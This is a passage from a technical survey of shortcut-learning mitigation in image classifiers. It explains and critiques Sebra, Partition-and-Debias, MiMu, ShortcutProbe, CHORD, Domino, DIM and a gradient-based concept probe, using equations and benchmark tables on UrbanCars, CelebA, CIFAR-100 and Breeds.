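Sebra repeats three steps in every epoch:

1. It removes each image whose right class now gets a probability above a fixed threshold. The image does not return.
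2. It gives each remaining image the weight $u=p^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a constant, and trains the network on the weighted loss.
3. It adds the removed images to the ranking, with the highest weights first.

The steps come from a single objective. For image $i$ in epoch $t$, let $v_i^t$ be 1 while the image remains in training and 0 afterwards, and let $L_i=-\ln p_i$ be its loss. Sebra alternates between the variables in

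$$\min_{\theta,u}\ \max_{v}\ \sum_i v_i^{t-1}\Big\{v_i^t u_i L_i-\lambda v_i^t+\beta\,(u_i\ln u_i-u_i)\Big\}.$$

For an image still in training, setting the derivative with respect to $u_i$ to zero gives $L_i+\beta\ln u_i=0$, so $u_i=p_i^{1/\beta}$. Maximizing over $v$ keeps an image as long as $u_iL_i$ is at least $\lambda$.

This last condition differs slightly from the removal rule. With $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, it keeps an image at $p=0.5$, where $u_iL_i=0.35$. It removes an image at $p=0.95$, where the product is 0.05, but also one at $p=0.05$, where the product is 0.15. A strict solution would discard some of the hardest images along with the easiest. Sebra's single threshold is more sensible than the objective from which Kappiyath and colleagues derive it.

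The weight $p^{1/\beta}$ is also the factor that generalised cross-entropy applies in LfF's biased network, with $q=1/\beta$. Sebra also removes learned images, which accounts for most of its success at ranking. Kappiyath and colleagues compared each ranking with the known cues using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement in order and 0 for none. On UrbanCars, ranking images by when standard training learned them scored 0.12. Removing learned images raised this to 0.79, and adding the weights raised it to 0.85. An earlier method, in which people inspect the network's features, scored 0.40.

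On UrbanCars, removing the images with the usual background would leave about 200 per class, of which 190 have the usual object, making the object the next easy cue. But every remaining urban car would have a country background and every remaining country car an urban one, so a network could classify all of them by reversing the background rule it learned first. This apparently did not disrupt the ranking. In the training curves, the network's agreement with the object and with the car body peaked at different times.

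### Contrastive training on the ranking

Once the images are ranked, Sebra trains a new classifier with a *contrastive loss*, which pulls the feature vectors of some pairs of images together and pushes others apart. For each image, the pairs to pull together consist of that image and others of the same class with a later rank. The pairs to push apart consist of that image and others of the same class with the same rank. With $z$ for the image's feature vector, $z_m^+$ for the vectors to pull closer and $z_n^-$ for those to push away, the loss is the average of

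$$-\log\frac{e^{z^\top z_m^+/\tau}}{\sum_{m}e^{z^\top z_m^+/\tau}+\sum_{n}e^{z^\top z_n^-/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes the pairs. An ordinary classification loss is added to it.

Pulling together the representations of a sedan in an alley and a sedan on a forest road favours features that don't depend on the background. Pushing apart the representations of two sedans in alleys discourages alley features, but it also discourages sedan features, since both images show a sedan. The pulled pairs and the classification loss have to offset the effect on sedan features.

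Sebra reaches 92.54% in-distribution accuracy on UrbanCars, with a background gap of -6.54 points, an object gap of -7.84 and a joint gap of -17.34. It narrows both single gaps compared with standard training, which none of LfF, JTT and EIIL does. Its accuracy on images with two uncommon cues is 75.2%, the same as group DRO with labels for both cues. Domain-independent training and the last-layer ensemble do much better on these images, but they need labels or named shortcuts. Sebra also needs a small validation set with shortcut labels to choose its settings.

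The results on CelebA are less clear. Here the task is to recognise smiling, and gender and age are the spurious attributes.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Gender gap | Age gap | Joint gap | Accuracy, both attributes uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard training | 96.4 | -22.7 | -2.0 | -43.8 | 52.7 |
| LfF | 95.1 | -24.1 | -1.3 | -42.3 | 52.9 |
| JTT | 91.9 | -31.1 | -3.5 | -45.9 | 46.0 |
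| DebiAN | 96.3 | -22.0 | -3.2 | -42.4 | 53.9 |
| Sebra | 88.6 | -2.2 | -6.9 | -20.4 | 68.3 |
| group DRO, with labels | 90.1 | -5.7 | -2.6 | -9.1 | 81.0 |

Sebra nearly closes the gender gap but widens the age gap from -2.03 to -6.89, a whac-a-mole effect. The standard deviation over training runs is about three points, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Accuracy on images where only age is uncommon falls from 94.4% to 81.7%, partly because Sebra is less accurate overall. Even before the correction, though, an uncommon age lowered the standard classifier's accuracy by another 21 points when gender was already misleading.

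Kappiyath and colleagues also report worst-group accuracies on CelebA of 65.3% for Sebra and 37.9% for group DRO. The group DRO figure is hard to reconcile with the method's narrow gaps, so this comparison is weak evidence.

On ImageNet, Sebra narrows the watermark gap from -26.6 to -14.8 and the background gap from -5.5 to -3.2, but lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.2 points. The last-layer ensemble, which has an augmentation designed for watermarks, did much better on watermarks and slightly worse on backgrounds.

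Sebra's assumption fails for images that are hard for other reasons. In another dataset, Sebra ranked mislabelled images and outliers last. Kappiyath and colleagues present this as a way to find labelling errors, but contrastive training would also pull correctly labelled images towards these mislabelled ones. Inspecting the ranking for UrbanCars also showed that the cars' colour and appearance correlate with the urban class, so the dataset has at least one cue that its makers did not plan.

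### Dividing the shortcuts by depth

*Partition-and-Debias* (Li, Vo and Nakayama, 2023) separates shortcuts by where in the network their features appear. It uses Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with seven spurious attributes: the digit's colour, size and position, the type and colour of the background texture, and an extra letter and its colour. Each attribute has a 95% probability of taking the value usually paired with the digit.

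They trained ResNet-18, a network with four successive blocks of layers, to recognise the digits. They then froze it and tested how well a small classifier could read each attribute from each block's output. Texture was easiest to read after the first block, position and size after the last, and the other attributes after the third. After the last block, every attribute except texture colour was easier to read than the digit itself.

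A correction at the end of the network would therefore come late for texture. Partition-and-Debias places an *expert* after each of the four blocks. It uses two copies of the ResNet-18 feature extractor, one meant to capture the object and the other the biases. The expert after block $i$ receives the concatenated features of both copies and has two classifiers, one producing a debiased prediction $\hat y_d^{(i)}$ and the other a biased prediction $\hat y_b^{(i)}$. A *gating module*, a single linear layer followed by a softmax, turns the four debiased predictions into weights $g_i$, and the final prediction is $\sum_i g_i\,\hat y_d^{(i)}$.

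In the initial stage, training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{cls}}&=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\Big[\alpha\,w^{(i)}\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat y_d^{(i)},y)+\mathrm{GCE}(\hat y_b^{(i)},y)\Big],\\
L_{\text{gate}}&=\mathrm{CE}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{4} g_i\,\hat y_d^{(i)},\,y\Big),\\
L_{\text{div}}&=\sum_{i=2}^{4}\exp\!\Big(-\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat y_b^{(i)},\hat y_b^{(i-1)}\big)\Big).
\end{aligned}$$

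CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, and GCE is the generalised version from LfF, which steers the biased classifiers towards easy cues. The constant $\alpha$ balances the two. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two predictions differ, so $L_{\text{div}}$ is smallest when neighbouring experts make different biased predictions. This is meant to make each expert capture different biases.

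The weight $w^{(i)}$ is supposed to be larger for images that the biased classifier gets wrong, as in LfF. But the published formula has the debiased classifier's loss in the numerator, which would do the opposite. This is probably a misprint, since Li, Vo and Nakayama say they follow LfF here.

A later stage adds a *counterfactual* loss, based on swapping features between images. If an image keeps its object features but receives another image's bias features, the debiased prediction should stay the same. If it keeps its bias features but receives another image's object features, the prediction should change. With $\hat y_{\text{pos}}^{(i)}$ for the prediction after a swap of bias features and $N^{(i)}$ for the set of predictions after swaps of object features, the loss is

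$$L_{\text{con}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log\frac{\exp\big(-\lVert\hat y_d^{(i)}-\hat y_{\text{pos}}^{(i)}\rVert\big)}{\sum_{y'\in N^{(i)}\cup\{\hat y_{\text{pos}}^{(i)}\}}\exp\big(-\lVert\hat y_d^{(i)}-y'\rVert\big)}.$$

As described, the method draws the other images at random, regardless of class. In a balanced two-class task, about half of the borrowed object features would come from the same class, and in those cases the loss would push the prediction to change when it should not.

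### Results with one to seven biases

The table gives accuracy on the test images. Modified IMDB contains faces to be classified as young or old, with gender and glasses as spurious attributes. BAR contains images of six actions, each tied to a typical place, and the X-ray data mix images from two sources.

| Method | Biased MNIST (7 biases) | Modified IMDB (2) | BAR (1) | Chest X-rays (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
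| standard training | 53.9 | 74.3 | 51.9 | 56.8 |
| LfF | 35.2 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 56.2 |
| DebiAN | 46.5 | 72.4 | 69.9 | 60.0 |
| Partition-and-Debias | 70.4 | 74.3 | 69.8 | 60.7 |

LfF and DebiAN improve on standard training by a wide margin on BAR but fall below it on both datasets with several biases. Partition-and-Debias gains 16.6 points on the dataset with seven biases but nothing on Modified IMDB, which has two. Li, Vo and Nakayama also built versions of Biased MNIST with one to seven biases, and Partition-and-Debias had the highest accuracy on each. Its accuracy fell after the fourth bias was added and then stayed almost level. It uses four experts however many shortcuts there are, because the number depends on the network's blocks.

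These tests involve several unknown shortcuts at once, but the only reported result is overall accuracy, which can't show whether the classifier came to rely less on all seven cues or less on some and more on others. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise lipstick, Li, Vo and Nakayama measured worst-group accuracy separately for each of four attributes. The average of the four rose from 57.4% to 60.0%.

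The ablations suggest that inferring the biases contributes little. A version with experts at every depth, but without the sample weights or the diversity and counterfactual losses, reached 67.5% on Biased MNIST, which was most of the gain over standard training. A version with several experts only after the last block reached 52.1%. The method therefore mainly assumes that the shortcuts' features lie at different depths, and that some intermediate block represents the object well enough to classify it.

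The gating module does not improve on the best expert either. On Biased MNIST, the expert after the third block got 70.7% on its own, slightly more than the weighted mixture. But choosing that expert requires knowing which one is best, and a plain average of the four got only 67.8%.

### Attention and overconfidence in Transformers

MiMu is a method for Transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn how much attention to give each. Its test images combine shifted backgrounds and watermarks. Before designing MiMu, Zhao and colleagues trained a large vision Transformer on each of several versions of ImageNet-9. Some versions contained only the objects, and others added the background, a watermark or both. They then tested each network on images with random backgrounds, random watermarks or both.

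The network trained with backgrounds did worst, and the one trained with watermarks did better. With both cues, accuracy fell between the two. Adding watermarks to the training images thus made the network less dependent on the background. Conversely, removing the watermarks from a training set that has both cues would leave the background as the only shortcut and lower accuracy on shifted images. Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a weak shortcut can increase reliance on a strong one.

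This finding is compatible with the large joint drop on UrbanCars, because Zhao and colleagues compare networks trained on different data, while the joint drop is the difference between one network's results on different test images.

MiMu trains two networks of the same design, one after the other. The *source model* minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on the squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which discourages confident mistakes. The *target model* then learns from the class labels and the source model's probabilities. While the target model trains, MiMu hides a random 10% of the patch positions in its attention weights and pulls the remaining weights towards those of the source model. A final step recalibrates the target model's probabilities.

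| Test images | Standard training | Source model alone | MiMu |
|---|---|---|---|
| random background | 77.1 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| random watermark | 73.6 | 80.7 | 80.4 |
| both random | 74.2 | 77.9 | 78.7 |

When two cues were shifted together, MiMu gained 4.5 points, while LfF, JTT, EIIL and DebiAN all stayed within 0.3 points of standard training. This test is milder than UrbanCars, because shifting both cues lowered the standard network's accuracy no more than shifting the watermark alone. MiMu's source model provides most of the gain by itself, so the penalty on confident mistakes may matter more than the masking.

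The method assumes that a classifier relying on shortcuts is overconfident and concentrates its attention on one region. The second assumption fits a watermark better than a background, because hiding a tenth of the patches leaves most of a background visible.

### Directions shared by mistaken images

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for shortcuts in the feature vectors of a trained network. If the network labels both a waterbird and a landbird as "waterbird", the two images may share a feature, such as water, that leads to that label. ShortcutProbe searches for a small set of directions that capture such features.

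Let the columns of a matrix $A$ be these directions. The part of a feature vector $v$ that lies along them is

$$P_Av=A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top v .$$

For each class $y$, the method takes the images that the network labels as $y$, correctly or not. It adjusts $A$ so that the last layer still predicts $y$ from $P_Av$ alone, with a penalty that keeps $P_Av$ close to $v$. Then it retrains the last layer to have a low loss on the full vectors and a high loss on the projected ones, by minimising the ratio of the first to the second. The images come from a held-out *probe set*, because the network may have memorised its training images and so make too few errors on them.

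The experiment closest to a test with several shortcuts uses CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with three race and two gender categories. Worst-group accuracy across the combinations rose from 22.0% under standard training to 75.0% with the method. Last-layer retraining balanced only by class reached 72.7% on the same held-out images, so most of the improvement does not require the detected directions. Zheng and colleagues do not report separate gaps for race and gender, so it is unclear whether the method reduces reliance on one at the expense of the other.

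They found that six directions worked best on CheXpert and note that this equals the number of spurious attributes. But those six attributes are combinations of race and gender. If the effects of race and gender were additive, three directions would be enough to represent them, so the match may be a coincidence. The method also helped when the directions were random.

ShortcutProbe chooses its settings by worst-class accuracy, so it needs no shortcut labels even for validation. It assumes that features shared by images with the same prediction but different labels are spurious. However, two classes can also share genuine features, as sedans and small vans do, and retraining would then reduce the last layer's reliance on them.

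### Evidence from other networks

A shortcut that is hard to isolate in one network's features may be easier to isolate in another's. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called CHORD. The method collects several sets of feature vectors, called *views*, for the same training images: those from the network to be corrected, those from other pretrained networks, and a rescaled version of the first set.

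In each view, CHORD computes the mean feature vector $\mu_k$ of every class and, for an image with features $z$ and label $y$, the difference

$$d=\lVert z-\mu_y\rVert^2-\min_{k\neq y}\lVert z-\mu_k\rVert^2 .$$

A positive value means the image lies closer to another class than to its own. This divides each class into typical images and outliers, as a guess about which images have the usual shortcut.

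CHORD then tests each guess in the features of the network to be corrected. It learns to shrink individual feature dimensions so that the typical images and outliers of a class both move towards the midpoint of their two means. If an outlier now lies closest to its own class, the guess has apparently captured something that was misplacing the image. CHORD collects these outliers from all views and retrains the last layer on batches with equal numbers of these outliers and typical images. The finished classifier runs without the other networks.

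CHORD assumes that the frozen features still contain enough information about the object, and that bias-conflicting images lie nearer to another class. Li, Liu and colleagues report that CHORD improves worst-group accuracy on seven benchmarks covering images, text, speech and medical scans. They formulate the problem with one spurious attribute per image and do not claim to mitigate several shortcuts jointly.

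Even if another view reveals a shortcut, CHORD accepts an image only if it is also an outlier in the network to be corrected. This could limit the benefit of using one view to reveal the background and another to reveal the object. On UrbanCars, a car with a misleading object and a helpful background may still lie closest to its own class in the network to be corrected. CHORD would then ignore the image, even if another network's features separated it clearly.

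## How are biased subgroups discovered, described and then repaired?

Most methods that infer shortcuts from training behaviour produce weights or groups of images, and the developer has to guess what those images have in common. Other methods look for *biased subgroups*, parts of a class on which the classifier is much less accurate, and describe each one in words.

CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, has 100 fine categories grouped into 20 broad classes of five. The aquatic mammals class contains beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales. In *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 using only the broad classes as labels. The model recognised 54.6% of aquatic mammals, but only 34% of beavers and 37% of whales. Their method, DIM (decomposition, interpretation and mitigation), is designed to find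 several such subgroups per class without subgroup labels. They compared it with two earlier methods.

### One direction per class

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) start with a trained classifier and a held-out set of images with class labels. They pass the images through CLIP, which turns images and phrases into vectors in one shared space. For each class, they then fit a linear support vector machine to find the flat boundary that best separates the images the classifier got right from those it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to this boundary represents what the errors have in common.

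Comparing a general caption with more specific ones gives a description of the direction in words. If $r$ is the vector for "a photo of a person" and $c$ is the vector for the same caption with "who is wearing eyeglasses" added, then $(c-r)/\lVert c-r\rVert$ represents what the extra words contribute. The specific caption whose difference vector lies furthest on the error side becomes the description.

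In a test on CelebA, the task was to tell old faces from young ones, and most of the old faces were men and most of the young ones women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors. The repair was less successful, as giving flagged training images double weight raised accuracy on old women only from 54.2% to 56.8%. Using the true gender labels to choose which images to double-weight reached only 56.9%, so better detection would hardly have helped.

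A single direction can only separate a class into two groups. If a classifier fails on both beavers and whales in the same class, the vectors for those images may have little in common apart from the errors. Jain and colleagues leave classes with several failure modes to future work.

### Clusters of similar errors

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, look for several groups at once by clustering. Each cluster $j$ has a share $p_j$ of the images, a bell-shaped distribution of CLIP vectors, and its own probabilities $P_j$ for the true label $y$ and the predicted label $\hat y$. The method chooses the clusters to maximise

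$$\sum_i\log\sum_j p_j\,\mathcal N(x_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\,\big[P_j(y_i)\,P_j(\hat y_i)\big]^{\gamma}.$$

A larger $\gamma$ groups images more by their type of error and less by how they look. Domino describes a cluster by subtracting the class's average vector from the cluster's average vector and finding the phrase that best matches the difference.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known weak groups, covering photographs, X-rays and brain recordings. It found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs in which the weakness came from a spurious correlation, it ranked the correct name for the group first in 41% of cases. But a much simpler method, which only sorts images by true and predicted label, was better at finding these groups than Domino's clustering. Sorting this way works well when most errors of one kind share a misleading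 cue. With two cues, it would put errors caused by the background in the same group as errors caused by the object.

### Decomposition

DIM replaces the clusters with a sequence of directions, using partial least squares (PLS). For the images of one class, let $x$ be an image's CLIP vector and $z$ a list of numbers describing how the classifier handled the image. Zhang and colleagues record the loss, the logit (the class score before it becomes a probability) and whether the answer was correct, in every epoch of training. They cite the *ZIN* impossibility result as a reason for needing such supervision. With $x$ and $z$ measured relative to their averages, PLS finds the directions $w$ and $h$ that solve

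$$\max_{\lVert w\rVert=\lVert h\rVert=1}\ \mathbb E\big[(w^\top x)(h^\top z)\big].$$

Here $u=w^\top x$ is the image's score along the direction $w$, and $v=h^\top z$ summarises the classifier's behaviour. The goal is to find the $w$ and $h$ that maximise the covariance of $u$ and $v$. If the rows of $X$ and $Z$ are the vectors $x$ and $z$ for all the images, the solution is the first pair of singular vectors of $X^\top Z$, which standard software computes directly.

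DIM then removes what it has found, a step called *deflation*. It predicts $x$ from $u$ and $z$ from $v$ by linear regression and keeps only the remainders:

$$x\leftarrow x-u\,\alpha,\qquad z\leftarrow z-v\,\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the regression coefficients. It repeats the search on the remainders until it has $n$ directions.

Suppose CLIP vectors have only two coordinates. The first measures the brightness of the water and the second measures how much the animal looks like a beaver, both relative to the average.

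| Photograph | Brightness | Beaver likeness | Loss | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beaver, bright water | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| beaver, dark water | -3 | 1 | 2 | -0.5 |
| dolphin, bright water | 3 | -1 | -2 | 0.5 |
| dolphin, dark water | -3 | -1 | -2 | -0.5 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions only by how much the vectors vary along them. Brightness has a variance of 9 and beaver likeness a variance of 1, so brightness is the first PCA direction. PLS also uses the classifier's loss and logit, and finds the direction that covaries most strongly with them. Averaging the products over the four photographs gives a covariance of 2 between likeness and loss, 1.5 between brightness and logit, and 0 for the other two pairs. The first PLS direction is therefore beaver likeness, which increases with the classifier's loss.

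Deflation then sets every likeness to zero and removes the loss. Only brightness and the logit remain, with a covariance of 1.5, so brightness becomes the second direction. If the loss had been the only signal, a second search would have had nothing to guide it. Under this scheme, PLS can find at most as many directions as there are independent signals, which is a good reason to record several signals over many epochs.

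Spread still affects PLS, because covariance grows with it. If the brightness values were 5 and -5, their covariance with the logit would be 2.5 and brightness would come first.

### From directions to weak subgroups

DIM then scores held-out images along all $n$ directions and assigns each image to the direction on which it scores highest. This assignment is a *pseudo-label* that stands in for the missing subgroup label. DIM measures the classifier's accuracy on each pseudo-labelled group and treats the $k$ least accurate groups as biased.

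In the example above, this rule loses the subgroup that PLS found. The beaver in bright water scores 1 for likeness and 3 for brightness, and the dolphin in bright water scores -1 and 3, so both go into the brightness group. The two animals in dark water both go into the likeness group. Each group is half beavers, and the classifier does equally well on both. Dividing each score by its spread would separate the dark-water beaver from the bright-water dolphin, but the other two photographs would each be tied between the two groups.

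The objective also does not determine the sign of a direction, which is a problem because the highest-score rule treats the two signs differently. Reversing both $w$ and $h$ leaves the covariance unchanged, so the first direction could point towards either beavers or dolphins.

An image can also belong to more than one subgroup, so Zhang and colleagues offer *soft labels*, which keep all of an image's scores instead of only the highest.

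### Descriptions

To describe a subgroup, DIM adds the subgroup's direction to CLIP's vector for "a photo of" the class and searches LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, for the closest matches. ChatGPT then summarises their captions. In the CIFAR-100 class of large man-made outdoor things, the images retrieved for DIM's two weak subgroups show bridges and roads. Domino's clusters mixed bridges with roads and houses with castles. When Zhang and colleagues replaced PLS with PCA, the direction for bridges got mixed up with water.

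They also applied DIM to Hard ImageNet, which has 15 classes with strong spurious cues and no known subgroups, and looked for five subgroups in each class. To decide which subgroups were biased, they measured how often a fine-tuned ResNet-50 still predicted the right class when the object was masked out, since a correct prediction must then rely on something else in the image.

| Class | Descriptions or cues for the two biased subgroups |
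|---|---|
| balance beam | little children playing; the women's uneven bars |
| dog sled | people skiing on snow; many dogs |
| seat belt | cars; belts |
| keyboard space bar | laptops; typewriters |
| hockey puck | roller skates; an ice hockey game |
| horizontal bar | javelins; barbells |

Many of these are plausible shortcuts, and a developer could use them to choose a targeted augmentation. But the retrieved pictures come from the web, not the classifier's own data, so they may reflect what LAION-5B contains near that point in CLIP's space. Zhang and colleagues infer from the javelins and barbells that the network recognises a horizontal bar by its shape and misclassifies these objects. Running the network on photographs of javelins would test this directly, but they report no such test. They also did not attempt a repair on Hard ImageNet.

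### Repair

DIM repairs the classifier in one of two ways. If there is a large pool of additional images, it adds those with the highest scores for the biased subgroups to the training set. Otherwise, it gives the training images pseudo-labels and uses these in group DRO or domain-independent training (DI).

Both methods normally need one group per image, so Zhang and colleagues adapt them to soft labels. Let $g_1,\dots,g_G$ be an image's soft labels, which sum to one, and $q_1,\dots,q_G$ the group weights. Soft group DRO multiplies the image's loss $\ell$ by $\sum_n q_n g_n$ and updates the weights by

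$$q_n\leftarrow q_n\exp\big(\eta\,\mathbb E[g_n\ell]\big),$$

rescaled to sum to one. An image that is 70% in a group with weight 0.3 and 30% in a group with weight 0.1 gets a factor of 0.24. In soft DI, the training prediction is the average of all the heads' outputs, weighted by the soft labels. On test images, soft DI works like ordinary DI.

These experiments use as many groups as there are subgroups in one class, which is five for CIFAR-100. Group 3 would then contain the third subgroup of every class, such as otters together with some kind of reptile. If so, group DRO could not give more weight to beavers without doing the same for 19 unrelated subgroups, which may have made its results worse.

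### How many biased subgroups does DIM find?

Zhang and colleagues test detection on CIFAR-100 and on Breeds, a subset of ImageNet with 13 classes of ten subgroups each. They define a subgroup as biased if its accuracy is below the median for its class, so two of every five subgroups in CIFAR-100 are biased. The similarity score compares each direction with CLIP's vector for a subgroup's name, using the best possible pairing of directions and names.

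| Measure | Jain and colleagues | Domino | DIM with PCA | DIM | DIM given the true subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| similarity, CIFAR-100 | 3.06 | 12.20 | 10.76 | 22.97 | 22.03 |
| similarity, Breeds | 3.45 | 10.3 | 7.56 | 24.15 | 25.26 |
| biased subgroups found, CIFAR-100 | 45.0% | 35.0% | 52.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| biased subgroups found, Breeds | 46.1% | 38.4% | 53.8% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

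DIM has the best results in every row among the methods without subgroup information, but it finds only 23 of the 40 biased subgroups on CIFAR-100. Picking two of the five subgroups in each class at random would find 16 (40%) on average, with a standard deviation of about three, so DIM is probably better than chance. PCA finds 21 without any information from the classifier, so DIM's lead of two subgroups is weak evidence for PLS. On Breeds, the median rule makes half of the subgroups biased, and random picking would find 50% of them.

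For the runs in the last column, Zhang and colleagues supervised DIM with features of the true subgroups instead of the classifier's behaviour, and it still found no more biased subgroups. Better training signals are therefore unlikely to help much. The limit may come from CLIP's vectors, the use of straight directions, or the rule that turns scores into pseudo-labels.

The similarity scores show a larger advantage for DIM, but their scale is unclear. The published formula sums the absolute cosines of all pairs. If the printed scores are that sum expressed as a percentage, 22.97 means an average absolute cosine of 0.046 across the five pairs. A random direction in 512 dimensions, the embedding size of a common version of CLIP, has an average absolute cosine of 0.035 with any given vector. If the printed scores are instead averages over the pairs, the average absolute cosine is 0.23, well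 above chance. Because the formula ignores signs, it also counts a direction pointing away from "beaver" as a match for it.

In these tests, DIM was given the number of subgroups per class, which a developer would rarely know. The exact number seems to matter little for the repair. On CIFAR-100, using three directions instead of five reduced the average accuracy on the two worst subgroups after adding data only from 40.35% to 39.22%.

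### Does the repair reach the weak subgroups?

The table shows accuracy on the worst and second-worst subgroup of each class, averaged over classes, and overall accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-100: worst | Second-worst | Overall | Breeds: worst | Second-worst | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard training | 24.8 | 33.6 | 44.4 | 52.4 | 58.4 | 72.7 |
| JTT | 26.9 | 34.6 | 48.5 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
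| group DRO, labels from Jain and colleagues' method | 26.7 | 34.5 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 69.6 | 76.9 |
| group DRO, Domino labels | 25.9 | 34.8 | 47.2 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 78.3 |
| group DRO, DIM labels | 27.2 | 35.8 | 48.3 | 66.8 | 72.5 | 80.7 |
| soft group DRO, DIM labels | 27.2 | 38.4 | 49.8 | 69.4 | 75.3 | 82.5 |
| soft DI, DIM labels | 26.8 | 37.1 | 48.9 | 68.2 | 75.3 | 86.7 |
| added data, Jain and colleagues' method | 33.7 | 41.9 | 53.1 | 71.6 | 79.5 | 89.7 |
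| added data, DIM | 35.6 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 89.7 |

(On CIFAR-100, the group DRO row with Domino labels has the same three accuracies as EIIL in the original table, so it may be a copying error.)

Without extra data, DIM improves little over JTT on the worst CIFAR-100 subgroups. DIM with soft group DRO reaches 27.2% accuracy, and JTT, which doesn't look for subgroups, reaches 26.9%. Each average covers about 2,000 test images, so the 0.3-point gap is smaller than the standard error of about one point. The advantage over JTT is more convincing on the second-worst subgroups (3.8 points) and on the worst Breeds subgroups (4.7 points). Soft labels beat hard labels in most comparisons.

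Adding data produces the largest gains, but it raises overall accuracy by nearly as much. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rises by 10.8 points on the worst subgroups and 10.3 overall. On Breeds, the gains are 20.1 and 17.0 points. Most of this improvement could come from having more training images of any kind. Zhang and colleagues do not report a comparison with randomly chosen images, which would show whether it does. Jain and colleagues made this comparison when they added 100 images per class to a different version of CIFAR-100. Random images raised overall accuracy from 69.6% to 71.2%, while the images selected by their method raised it to 72.0% and helped the rare subgroups more.

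Every correction also improved overall accuracy on Breeds, by up to 14 points even without new images, whereas almost every correction for shortcuts on UrbanCars lowered accuracy on ordinary images. The standard Breeds classifier was probably not trained as well as it could have been, which would make all the gains look larger.

### Subclasses are not shortcuts

These benchmarks test whether DIM can find hard subclasses. A beaver is a kind of aquatic mammal, whereas a country background is incidental to whether an image shows a truck. Beavers aren't rare in CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images of each fine category, but the classifier may find them hard because they are small, brown and easily confused with other animals. Higher accuracy on beavers is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has stopped using a shortcut. The experiments also can't reveal a whac-a-mole effect, because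 they don't measure the gap for each cue separately.

UrbanCars would be a more suitable test. Each class has four subgroups but only two cues, so two directions could in principle describe them all, and $K$ cues would need $K$ directions rather than $2^K$ groups. But uncommon backgrounds and uncommon objects both raise the loss, so the first direction could easily blend the two. Signals from early epochs might help separate them, because the network relies on the background much more than the object at first.

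The second difficulty is that deflation forces each new direction to be at right angles to the earlier ones. The background and object directions that Mertia and colleagues estimated in CLIP are only about 55 degrees apart, so DIM could not return both exactly.

### Gradient probes in a frozen classifier

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, search the classifier's own features instead of CLIP's. Their method needs a trained classifier and a held-out *audit set* with class labels, but no shortcut labels or retraining. The Domino experiments offer some support for this choice. The classifier's features were much worse than CLIP's for finding rare or mislabelled groups, but nearly as good for finding groups caused by a spurious correlation, probably because a network that relies on a cue has to represent it.

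The method first looks for recurring visual patterns. For each class, it cuts the audit images that the classifier assigns to that class into patches and collects the patches' feature vectors in a matrix $A$. It then uses non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate $A$ as $UW^\top$, where neither $U$ nor $W$ has negative entries. The columns of $W$ are called *concepts*, and the entries of $U$ measure how strongly each concept appears in each patch. Vitry and colleagues used ten concepts per class on Waterbirds. Some represent vegetation or open water, and others represent parts of birds.

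The next step is to find out which concepts are spurious. For a misclassified image with features $a$ and label $y$, the method calculates the change in features that would reduce the loss:

$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L(a,y).$$

The classifier's weights stay fixed. After setting negative entries of $a'$ to zero, the method checks which concepts are present in $a$ and in $a'$. If the classifier recognizes a waterbird in front of water but not one in a forest, the simplest correction for the second image is to add water. If it mistakes a landbird at sea for a waterbird, the correction is to remove the water. A genuine bird feature should change less, because the misclassified waterbird already has it and the landbird lacks it.

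The *bias score* of a concept for class $y$ is the average of how often the step adds the concept to images of class $y$ that the classifier missed and how often it removes the concept from images wrongly assigned to $y$. Changes in the opposite direction count against each rate. If the step adds water to 80% of the missed waterbirds and removes it from 60% of the images wrongly classified as waterbirds, the score is 0.7. The method treats concepts with a score above 0.55 as spurious, subtracts them from the feature vector of every new image, and rescales the result to the vector's original length before the last layer classifies it.

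| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | After suppressing the flagged concepts | After suppressing random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| coloured digits, audit set biased like the training data | 31.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |
| coloured digits, unbiased audit set | 31.2 | 15.0 | 4.6 |
| coloured digits, audit set with different colours | 31.2 | 30.4 | 19.1 |

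On Waterbirds, suppression raises worst-group accuracy by a large margin, and random suppression does not reproduce the gain. Accuracy over all the test images also rises, from 82.1% to 86.4%. But the starting point is low, and even after suppression, worst-group accuracy is ten points below that of the larger, uncorrected network in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments.

The CelebA result is harder to interpret. The flagged concepts show hair, lips, eyes and dark backgrounds, and correlate only weakly with gender. Hair is relevant to recognising blond hair, so the method may be removing genuine evidence as well as spurious evidence. The same seems to happen with the coloured digits, where suppression lowers worst-group accuracy in all three settings. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape are too entangled in the digits to be removed separately.

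### Can the probe handle several cues?

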